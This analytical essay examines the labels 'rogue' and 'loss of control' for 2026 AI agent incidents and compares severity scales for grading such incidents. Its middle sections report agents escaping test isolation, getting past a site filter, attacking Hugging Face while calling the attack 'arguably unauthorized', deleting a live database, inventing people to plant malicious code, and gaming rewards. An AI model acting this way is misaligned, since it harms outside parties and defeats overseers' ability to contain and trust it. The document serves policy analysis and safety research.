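Glyn Moody, writing in Techdirt, objects to the anthropomorphism of "rogue", which he thinks makes good clickbait but hinders understanding. He still takes the danger seriously and describes the agents as having evaded containment.

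The journalist Eoin Higgins goes further in *There are no "rogue" AI agents* (2026), arguing that the word implies an agent independently decided to do something prohibited, whereas OpenAI's agents did things that were "unexpected—but not restricted". He was writing about the September disclosures that agents collecting data from government websites had resorted to hacking when ordinary methods failed. His evidence that nobody had restricted them is a post in which Altman referred to a review of the agents' "use of internet access". This evidence is weak, because a company can give an agent internet access and still forbid it to hack.

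Whether the objection is right depends on the incident:

| Incident | Did the testers intend internet access? | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | No | Isolation controls, which the agents got round |
| Anthropic's test runs | No, but a mistake left it open | Instructions described a simulation and set no limits on access |
| AISI's hacking test | Yes | No explicit list of prohibited actions |
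| OpenAI agents at a UN data site | Apparently | The site's own filter, which the agents got round |
| OpenAI agent on 20 September | Only through a filter | The filter, which had a gap |

Higgins's description fits the AISI test best. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI had deliberately provided internet access and that the agents had not been "explicitly told what they were prohibited from doing" there. The description also fits the Anthropic runs fairly well, but it is wrong about the Hugging Face case. It also doesn't fit another OpenAI case that IST describes, in which a model was told to post its results only to an internal channel but spent about an hour finding a way out of its test environment to post them publicly.

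According to Ruiz, agents accessed the UN data site more than 16,000 times and got around a filter that was blocking them. Even if OpenAI never told its agents to respect such filters, the site's owners had made clear that they didn't want this access. "Not restricted" can therefore only mean that OpenAI hadn't restricted the agents. That is a criticism of OpenAI, and it doesn't settle whether anyone was in control.

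Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects to "loss of human control" as well as "rogue". In a post quoted by Common Dreams, she blames the terms for "groupthink" among people who can't tell autonomy from a faulty reward function, the part of training that scores a model's behaviour. OpenAI's investigation partly supports her. The company found that training had reinforced complicated forms of cheating, and it names cheating as a primary driver of the incident.

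But a faulty reward explains why the agents did what they did. Whether people lost control depends on whether they could see and stop it. A lorry whose brakes fail because of a faulty valve is still out of control. Khlaaf's point is a stronger objection to "rogue" than to "loss of control", because only "rogue" suggests a motive.

### Whether the word shifts blame

The other complaint about "rogue" is that it excuses companies from responsibility. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, took this view at a Reuters event on 25 September. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Ferguson argued that when a tool does what somebody told it to do, nobody asks what to do about the tool. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that Ferguson promised to resist "this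 anthropomorphizing of these tools" while he is chairman.

Ferguson also said that when companies claimed a system had slipped out of human control, the audit trails later showed that it had done what it was told. This is only partly true of the Hugging Face incident. The agents were trying to solve the hacking exercises they had been given, but nobody had told them to attack another company. One agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its written reasoning, then continued with it.

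Ferguson's legal conclusion doesn't depend on that claim. If a dog slips its lead and bites the postman, the owner has lost control of the dog and still has to pay. Similarly, a company can be fully responsible for an agent it failed to control, often because of that failure. The argument about blame is therefore no reason to avoid the term "loss of control", as long as people say whose control was lost.

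In one of Brinsa's examples, the word "rogue" did hide the useful explanation. In late April, a coding agent at PocketOS, a small software company, deleted the company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. Most headlines said the AI had gone rogue. The agent had broken written safety rules, but it had also found a key that could delete live data, and the cloud provider did not ask for confirmation. Whatever the agent's disposition, the company could have prevented the loss by keeping that key out of its reach.

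Describing the agents as "rogue" has not protected the companies much so far. The FTC has opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. A group of state attorneys general instructed OpenAI to preserve its records, a House subcommittee asked for a briefing, and there is a lawsuit over the Hugging Face hack. Investigators have focused on the people who ran the tests, though the word "rogue" may still influence a jury or a voter.

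Companies are more likely to escape liability under criminal law. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that hacking laws fit agents badly. The main federal statute requires a person to "intentionally access" a computer, and a company whose agent got into one can say that nobody intended it. That gap comes from the statute's wording and would remain even if journalists stopped using the word "rogue."

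### The survey of firms whose agents "went rogue"

In late September, headlines applied the word "rogue" to much milder events. *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* (Cawley, 2026) and The News International's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent went rogue* (2026) both reported a survey of 685 chief information officers in eight countries. The headlines refer to the 53% of British respondents, compared with 31% overall, who had seen an agent break company policy in a way that affected the business or its customers.

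A customer service agent that gives a 20% refund where the policy allows 10% would count in the survey, as would one that someone had set up with the wrong policy. An incident can count without anyone having tried and failed to stop the agent, so the survey mostly measures something closer to operator displeasure than to loss of oversight, though it could also include serious failures.

The Harris Poll ran the survey for Dataiku, which sells software for building and managing AI systems and so benefits when executives worry about managing their agents. That doesn't make the figures wrong, and the size of the British sample may be a bigger weakness. An earlier Harris survey for Dataiku covered 600 chief information officers, only 75 of them from the UK, according to Digitalisation World's *UK CIOs grapple with AI Agent control*. If the September sample was about as large, the margin of error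 on 53% is roughly 11 percentage points either way, so the true share could easily be under half.

Other journalists described similar events more calmly. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reported an even higher figure, from a survey by the research firm EMA. "Out of scope" roughly describes what happened, whereas "gone rogue" groups a wrong refund with an attack on a company by 700 agents, which the public had heard about two months earlier.

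### Dismissal and attention

Some reactions to the incidents of 2026 were dismissive, but there was not the general indifference one would expect if years of warnings had left people unable to respond. On 14 September President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Pinsent Masons mentions commentators who suspected that the incidents were a stunt to show off powerful products. But within two days of OpenAI's first disclosure, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reported criticism of the company and demands for more detail.

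Ferguson, by contrast, distrusts the companies giving the warnings because of what they stand to gain. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules while also seeking exemptions from competition law. Jones's essay for Pull the Plug, which accused the industry of crying wolf, also focuses on who is giving the warnings. Fewer false alarms, or a stricter use of "loss of control", would do little to persuade people who distrust the source of the warnings.

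The evidence that such warnings drew attention is stronger. In early September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". The post passed 100 million views within days, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Jan Leike's very similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about one million in its first 48 hours. Several Anthropic researchers publicly backed Coxon. Within about two days, Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister had called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

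People also acted. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter in July asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. On 25 September, for the second time in under three months, OpenAI paused training, testing and running its most capable models with tools. By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in Transformer, but none had become law.

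Even the White House softened its position slightly. Trump rejected calls for a coordinated slowdown, Zweifel-Keegan writes, but officials began reminding companies that existing laws apply to AI. About two weeks after the "hoax" remark, the leading developers made safety commitments at the White House.

The number of views a warning gets is a poor measure of how many people believe it. Lichtenberg points to research on "availability cascades", in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it. A cascade can spread a true warning or a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience doesn't show that people found the warning more credible than Leike's. Some of the 100 million views must have come from people who thought it was nonsense. A company's decision to stop its own training runs, at great expense, is better evidence that somebody took the danger seriously.

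### Had AI researchers cried wolf before?

People who defend AI researchers against the charge of crying wolf often reply that few of the researchers' warnings have turned out false. Critics most often cite GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019, as a counterexample. OpenAI held back the full version because it feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, then released larger and larger versions over nine months. When it published the full model in November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far, and people have joked ever since about the model that was "too dangerous to release".

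The case is a weaker example of a false alarm than the joke suggests. In its announcement, OpenAI named possible misuses without giving their probability, and described its decision as an experiment that might not be right. The precaution delayed researchers' access to one model by a few months. Under the meteorologists' cost–loss rule, such a minor precaution can be sensible even if the harm never appears. But most people never read the announcement. They remember that a company called its own product dangerous and nothing happened, which is what outsiders usually see in a false alarm.

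An early prediction by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI risk, failed more clearly. In the late 1990s, aged about 20, Yudkowsky argued that advanced nanotechnology would probably arrive by 2010 and would by default kill everyone. The researcher Ben Garfinkel cited this in 2022 as a reason to defer less to Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk. The prediction was wrong, but it concerned a different technology, and other AI researchers can hardly be held responsible for it.

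The main weakness of the "few false predictions" defence is that few of the predictions could have failed. The best-known warnings from 2023, such as the one-sentence statement on extinction that hundreds of researchers and executives signed, give no dates for the harms they warn of.

Narrower warnings can be checked, and events in 2026 supported some of them. In April and June 2025, IST ran exercises simulating a loss-of-control emergency at an AI company. It concluded that companies' monitoring lagged well behind what current and near-future models could do. A year later, OpenAI's agents had unintended internet access for almost eight weeks before its leaders understood what was happening. Researchers had also long predicted, correctly, that capable models would exploit flaws in their tests to get a better score. These successes make the people who issued the warnings somewhat more credible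 on related questions. They are much weaker evidence about whether an AI system will one day permanently escape everyone's control, which requires capabilities that none of these agents showed.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out other harms?

Some critics are less concerned about credibility than about distraction. They argue that people who hear mostly about runaway AI will worry less about biased hiring software or invaded privacy. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025).

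Three online experiments in the United States and Britain included 10,800 people in total. Participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic danger, about its present harms or about its benefits, and then rated how much various risks concerned them. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them much more to begin with.

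This is good evidence against one version of the distraction argument, because Hoes and Gilardi chose what each participant read. But a person can easily worry about two things at once, while a legislative committee has a limited number of hearings and a newspaper has one front page. The experiments couldn't show whether those institutions drop one subject to make room for another, or what happens after months of headlines rather than a few minutes of them. The FTC's investigation is one small counterexample from 2026, since it reportedly covers both how AI companies handle consumer data and how they contain their agents.

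Hoes and Gilardi also did not test label inflation. Their participants could easily tell a headline about extinction from one about bias, but someone who reads that loss-of-control incidents have doubled cannot tell from the label what kind of incidents they were.

### Did loose language weaken the response?

The Loss of Control Observatory's monthly counts of disobedient agents can't be why officials began ignoring warnings about loss of control. The Observatory opened only in February 2026, and officials were already ignoring these warnings in 2023 and 2024, when the well-known ones were about future catastrophes and nobody was publishing such counts.

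The order of events also counts against the strongest version of the critics' case. News of a "record" number of loss-of-control incidents, most of them minor, came out at the end of August. Less than two weeks later, Coxon's warning reached a far larger audience than any previous resignation had, so the August headlines had not left the public too tired to listen.

A weaker version could still be true. The response might have been larger, or Congress might have passed a law by December, if journalists had kept "loss of control" and "rogue" for the worst cases. Nobody can test this, because too much else changed at the same time. Lichtenberg notes that American opinion turned against data centres in February and March, which gave people a reason unrelated to agents to resent AI companies. Sharma resigned just as opinion was turning and got little notice. The Hugging Face attack and months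 of further anger about data centres came between that resignation and Coxon's, and Coxon's colleagues spoke up in support. Any of these might explain why the two resignations were received differently.

The first people to respond probably didn't rely on the label. Hugging Face's staff saw an intruder in their own systems, and OpenAI's saw a security alert and then the logs. Their response is therefore weak evidence of how people who see only a headline would react.

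OpenAI's next disclosures may provide a better test. Altman expects them to be milder than the first, and argues that many companies would not bother to report some of these incidents, such as a model logging in with a password somebody had posted online. If newspapers call every incident "rogue", the label will fit fewer and fewer of them, even though the reports themselves are accurate. Researchers could grade each disclosure for severity without seeing the coverage, then check whether journalists and officials respond more slowly to later incidents than to equally severe earlier ones.

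## Grading incidents by severity

The main proposed fix for label inflation is to keep recording minor events but give them a lower grade or another name. Suppose trackers record 1,000 events in a year, 18 of them serious. They put the 100 most alarming events in an upper grade, and 10 of those are serious. An emergency team that responds only to the upper grade will find a serious event one time in ten. Researchers can still look for the other eight serious events among the 900 in the lower grade.

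Grading incidents by severity works only if people agree on what makes one incident worse than another. Three recent proposals grade incidents by the damage they cause, by how the AI system behaved and by what it would take to contain the system.

### Apollo's three tiers

Stix and colleagues, who warned of "crying wolf" in their comparison of definitions, proposed grading incidents on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects, and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, both by stopping the AI system from doing more damage and by halting whatever it has already set off. They compare interrupting harm to stopping a row of dominoes partway through its fall, without standing the fallen ones back up.

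They divide events into three tiers:

- Deviation: some harm or inconvenience, relatively easy to contain
- Bounded Loss of Control: great damage, difficult but possible to contain
- Strict Loss of Control: maximal and permanent harm, such as human extinction

The top tier of Apollo's taxonomy is much narrower than the strict sense of "loss of control" in the International AI Safety Report. A runaway system that governments could regain control of at enormous expense meets the report's definition, but Apollo would class it as Bounded.

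To see where researchers' own examples fall, Stix and colleagues estimated the economic cost of 12 scenarios from the literature.

| Scenario | Estimated cost | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction (four scenarios) | $543.5 trillion each | Strict |
| An AI system releases a lethal virus | $120 trillion | Bounded |
| People shut down an automated economy they depend on | $16.7 trillion | Bounded |
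| An AI system helps terrorists make biological weapons | $14.4 trillion | Bounded |
| A security system locks staff out of hospitals and ports | $13.3 trillion | Bounded |
| A military system misreads Chinese manoeuvres | $5.5 trillion | Bounded |
| Grid-management systems cause months of blackouts | $2.26 trillion | Bounded |
| An email assistant gradually makes people anxious | $6.3 billion a year | Bounded |
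| An AI system steals money and bribes its overseers | $3 billion | Bounded |

The line between Deviation and Bounded comes from the Strategic National Risk Assessment of 2011, in which American officials set how much damage makes a disaster a national-level event. For a cyberattack on data, the threshold was $1 billion, or about $1.4 billion after inflation. All 12 scenarios are above it. Stix and colleagues infer that "loss of control" does not cover events below the line, so a Deviation is a separate category rather than a mild loss of control. One of their examples of a Deviation is an OpenAI agent that bought something when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest option.

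The gap above the threshold is smaller than Stix and colleagues suggest. They give $30 billion as the lowest estimate in a note on their chart, but their appendix, the source of the figures above, includes one of $3 billion, about twice the threshold. The 2011 assessment also used a lower threshold of $100 million for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, but they chose the highest one available. They say that none of their boundaries is exact.

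### What a price leaves out

Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for both severity and persistence, so every scenario lies on the diagonal of their chart and the second axis adds no information. They argue that harm that is harder to interrupt lasts longer and so costs more, as with blackouts and recessions. They accept that severity and persistence won't always match, and that cost may not be the best measure of either.

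In the email assistant scenario, people use an assistant to rewrite their messages, and over several years they become anxious about writing without it and quick to take offence. To estimate the cost, Stix and colleagues assume that 1% of American adults, or 2.74 million people, develop an anxiety disorder with medical costs of $2,305 a year each. The total is well above the threshold. But nothing in the scenario prevents the assistant's makers from changing it or switching it off once they notice the harm. The scenario still ranks as more severe than one in which an agent can't be stopped but does no damage.

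The threshold is also hard to apply to deaths. The pandemic and extinction estimates value a life at $50,000, so the $1.4 billion threshold equals 28,000 deaths. Read literally, an event that killed 20,000 people and did no other damage would be a Deviation. Stix and colleagues would surely reject that, since they reserve the tier for limited harm, but a regulator would need a separate limit for deaths, like the one in California's SB 53.

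The taxonomy leaves out gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly hand over so many decisions to AI systems that they can no longer take them back. Stix and colleagues left it out because they considered its outcome too uncertain, and they list how to quantify it as an open question. They also call loss of control a potentially "creeping problem", because nobody may be able to identify when it happened. An incident correctly graded as a Deviation can therefore need a higher grade a year later if it turns out to have been the start of something worse.

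### Warning levels and containment classes

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. Its seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised acquisition of resources, competent pursuit of the wrong goal, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour. Its scale has six levels, from 0 to 5, although IST, which published the work, describes it as having five.

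| Level | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators observed anywhere |
| 1 | Indicators observed only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies finding the same indicator |
| 3 | Consistent patterns across different uses, two or more indicators in one system, or growing frequency and sophistication |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm; or systems able to operate outside their limits and undermine safeguards |
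| 5 | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective and harm at scale; or a system pursuing its own objectives with cascading effects |

Ritika Verma, one of the researchers, told IST's newsletter that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse what is happening.

The conditions are hard to apply consistently. IST rated the agent incidents of summer 2026 at Level 2, yet it found three indicators in AISI's most serious case, in which an agent invented people to get malicious code accepted. Two indicators in one system meet a condition for Level 3, and three in a single case meet one of the conditions for Level 4. One can reasonably argue against Level 4 because such incidents were not widespread and AISI found no harm. It is harder to see why the case fell short of Level 3, since meeting any one of that level's conditions is enough.

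Gruetzemacher begins with a different distinction, between events after which regaining control would be extremely costly and events after which it would be impossible. No response plan can help with the second kind, so the aim is to prevent them by making infrastructure harder for an AI system to take over. Gruetzemacher divides the first kind into adversarial events, in which an AI system intentionally undermines human control, and accidental ones, which result from how systems interact or from people's dependence on them.

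Accidental events need circuit breakers, like the automatic halts on stock exchanges, which interrupt a runaway process and can be reset quickly. Adversarial events need escalating measures that stay in place until someone has verified that the threat is gone. If responders mistake an adversarial event for an accident, they may restore the network while a hidden copy of the system is waiting for them to do so.

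Both kinds have three classes, which depend on how much infrastructure people would have to restrict:

- Class 0: targeted measures, affecting at most a single data centre
- Class 1: substantial restrictions on computing or networks, such as closing a cloud region
- Class 2: emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure such as power

Gruetzemacher also names the least severe events. "Sub-LOC" means that oversight has deteriorated but people have a straightforward way to regain full control. A "nuisance rogue" is an AI that resists shutdown or tries to preserve itself but lacks the ability or access that would make it hard to contain. Unlike Apollo's tiers, the taxonomy includes gradual disempowerment, which it classifies as an accidental event called "slow capture".

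### The same incidents on all three scales

Four hypothetical incidents show where the scales differ. Three have already appeared: the edited price file, the ignored "stop", and the agent that copies itself across rented servers to translate poetry. Governments could stop that agent only by shutting down whole cloud regions. In the fourth, a faulty AI system cuts power to several cities and causes $5 billion in losses before operators switch to manual control six hours later.

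| Incident | Apollo | IST | Gruetzemacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited price file | Deviation | Level 0 or 2 | Sub-LOC |
| Ignored "stop" | Deviation | Level 2, unless caused by a bug | Sub-LOC or nuisance rogue |
| Six-hour blackout | Bounded, by cost | Level 2 or 4 | Sub-LOC |
| Poetry translator | No clear tier | Level 4 | Adversarial, probably Class 1 |

The scales mostly rate the first two incidents as minor. IST's level for the price file depends on whether disobeying one instruction counts as pursuing the wrong goal. For the ignored "stop", both IST's and Gruetzemacher's grades depend on the cause, because the agent wasn't resisting anybody if the software delivered the message late.

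Whether the blackout ranks above or below the poetry translator depends on the scale. The blackout is far worse by cost, but by difficulty of containment it ranks no higher than the price file, because the operators only had to switch to manual control. IST's scale doesn't place the blackout clearly. It was an isolated incident with no deception, but it caused measurable harm, which is one of the conditions for Level 4.

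The poetry translator does almost no damage, which suggests a Deviation, but Deviations are supposed to be easy to contain. It would qualify as Bounded only if the grading included the cost of closing the cloud regions, and governments might reasonably decide that the translator doesn't justify closing them. Yet it is the only one of the four that meets the strict definition of loss of control.

Real incidents also get different grades on different scales. IST gave the Hugging Face attack Level 2 out of 5, whereas Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* puts OpenAI's models at the highest level of the security company's own scale, which measures autonomy, because the agents had carried out a whole cyberattack by themselves. The attack would almost certainly be a Deviation on Apollo's scale, because the immediate damage was limited.

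These grades can all be correct, since they measure different things. A disaster agency needs to know the damage, and a response team needs to know what it would take to stop the system. Quoting "Level 2" or "highest level" without saying what the level measures can mislead readers.

### How the nuclear industry grades near misses

A scale based on harm will give a low grade to a harmless event that reveals a serious weakness. It would have given the lowest grade to the earlier OpenAI models' abandoned attempts to leave their test environment, because those attempts caused no harm.

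The nuclear industry has a partial solution in the International Nuclear Event Scale, which the International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced in 1990. It runs from 1 to 7, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Levels 1 to 3 are "incidents" and levels 4 to 7 are "accidents". Chernobyl and Fukushima are at Level 7 and Three Mile Island is at Level 5. Events with no safety significance are rated 0 and called "deviations", as in Apollo's taxonomy.

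Assessors separately rate harm to people and the environment, damage to the barriers and controls inside a plant, and failures of "defence in depth", the layers of safeguards meant to prevent an accident. The event gets the highest of the three ratings. A 1989 fire at the Vandellós plant in Spain released no radioactive material, but it was rated Level 3 because it disabled several safety systems and so few safeguards were left. Level 3 is the maximum for a failure of defence in depth alone, so a near miss can be graded as serious but is never classed as an accident.

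An AI scale could do the same by grading incidents on which safeguards failed and which remained. When the agent ignored "stop", one safeguard failed, but the engineer could still kill the process. In the AISI case, the attempt to plant malicious code failed because a human maintainer rejected the code. That near miss would deserve a higher grade than the ignored "stop", although neither did much harm.

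The comparison with nuclear incidents is limited because nuclear engineers know which safeguards a reactor has and what is likely to happen if they all fail. AI researchers don't yet know this about AI systems, so they would often be guessing how close a near miss had come to an accident.

### Why colour-coded terrorism alerts lost credibility

Grading a warning doesn't guarantee that people will take it seriously. In March 2002 the United States introduced terrorism alerts with five colours, from green for low risk to red for severe. Seven years later, a task force reviewing the system for the Department of Homeland Security found indifference at best and, at worst, "a disturbing lack of public confidence", according to Government Executive's *Task force proposes new three-level alert system* (2009).

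Fran Townsend, one of the task force's chairs, explained in a conference call that the alert level went up but had no reliable way of coming down, according to the Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009). She also called for alerts limited to the places or industries at risk, with details of the threat, advice on what to do and an explanation afterwards of what had happened. Harold Schaitberger, a council member, said New York and Washington seemed to have been on "permanent orange" since 2001.

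By 2011 the threat level had stayed the same for nearly five years, at orange for aviation and yellow for everything else (The Washington Times, 2011). Janet Napolitano, the homeland security secretary, said the system had "faded in utility, except for late-night comics". She replaced it with two kinds of alert, "elevated" and "imminent". *The New National Terrorism Advisory System* (The White House, 2011) promised that these would give people more detailed information.

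The same colours had worked reasonably well for police, fire departments and other institutions. According to the review's executive summary, which the website Security Debrief republished, these organisations had drawn up detailed plans for each level. The task force was evenly split on whether to keep the colours. If the colours stayed, its members recommended only three levels, with an automatic return to the lowest within 15 days unless credible intelligence justified a higher one.

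The review relied on the judgement of its members and the experts they consulted, so it can't separate distrust caused by the scale from distrust caused by the officials using it. But it plausibly explains that the two audiences differed because police chiefs knew what to do when the level changed, while most of the public did not. By that standard, Gruetzemacher's classes are the most promising of the three AI scales, because each class comes with a list of measures.

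IST's levels could get stuck just as the terrorism alerts did. They depend on what has ever been observed, so the risk could never return to Level 1 now that incidents have occurred outside the laboratory. A rule like the task force's would fix this, for example by counting only incidents from the past year. Apollo's tiers don't have this problem, because they describe separate events rather than a continuing state of alert.

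IST also drew on the World Health Organization's pandemic phases, which measured how far a disease had spread, not how ill it made people. Swine flu therefore reached the top phase in June 2009 although most cases were mild, and critics accused the organisation of exaggerating. IST's lower levels have a similar weakness, since a trivial fault found in many products could reach Level 3 while a single dangerous escape stays at Level 2.

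### Who assigns the grade

AI companies know the most about their own incidents, but they also have reasons to grade them as less severe. They can underestimate costs or call an adversarial event an accident. Apollo's threshold is so high, at $1.4 billion, that they may be able to classify an embarrassing incident as a mere deviation without breaking the rules.

The nuclear scale has a milder version of this problem, because each country rates its own events. Japan rated Fukushima at Level 4 on 12 March 2011, raised it to 5 six days later and reached 7 only on 12 April. France's nuclear regulator had publicly suggested a 5 or 6 within days of the accident. Some of the delay was understandable, because Japanese officials were still working out how much radiation had escaped. But other countries could challenge the rating because radiation spreads beyond the plant.

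An AI incident can stay entirely inside a company. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a think tank, cites Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, who argues that companies face more pressure to disclose incidents that harm outsiders. The incidents that reach the public may therefore be only "the tip of the iceberg". Under a grading system, harmless near misses would be the easiest to leave out, even though they are the most important events to include in a record of precursors.

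Outside graders would help, but only if they had enough information. IST could rate the summer's incidents because the companies and AISI had published accounts of them, though it noted that the accounts varied a lot in detail. If companies had to publish what the system did, which safeguards failed and how people stopped it, anyone who distrusted the official grade could grade the incident themselves.

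People can only grade the severity of incidents they have noticed. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has fallen behind what AI systems can do. A scale based on reported incidents would have shown nothing unusual during the weeks before OpenAI's leaders understood what their agents were doing.

### Whether headlines keep the grade

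Even an accurate grade is of little use to the public if journalists leave it out. The Loss of Control Observatory scores its incidents from 0 to 9, but The News International reported only that "AI loss of control incidents" had hit a record high in its August 2026 headline. ABC News had no grade to include in its July headline about models breaking free, because IST's rating came two weeks later. A grade that takes two weeks will usually come too late for the first and most widely read reports.

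Journalists do report some severity grades. Newspapers around the world reported that Japan had raised Fukushima to Level 7, and weather reports routinely give a hurricane's category. Editors keep these numbers because they come from a recognised authority and readers have some idea of what they mean. AI incidents have several competing scales, and few readers would know whether Level 2 is good or bad.

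Editors are less likely to drop a tier's severity from a headline if the tier has a separate name instead of a number. They can shorten "Level 2 loss of control" or "bounded loss of control" to "loss of control", which makes the headline much more alarming. "Deviation" avoids this problem because it doesn't contain the phrase. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of the work by Stix and colleagues, recommends that laws and policy documents also keep the tiers apart, since confusing them could lead officials to overreact to minor failures and underprepare for serious ones.

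A bland name can mislead too. "Deviation" would fairly describe the edited price file, but it would make the AISI agent's campaign against a software maintainer sound trivial. "Near miss" would suit that case better, because it makes clear that nothing terrible happened but still gives people a reason to ask what prevented a worse outcome.
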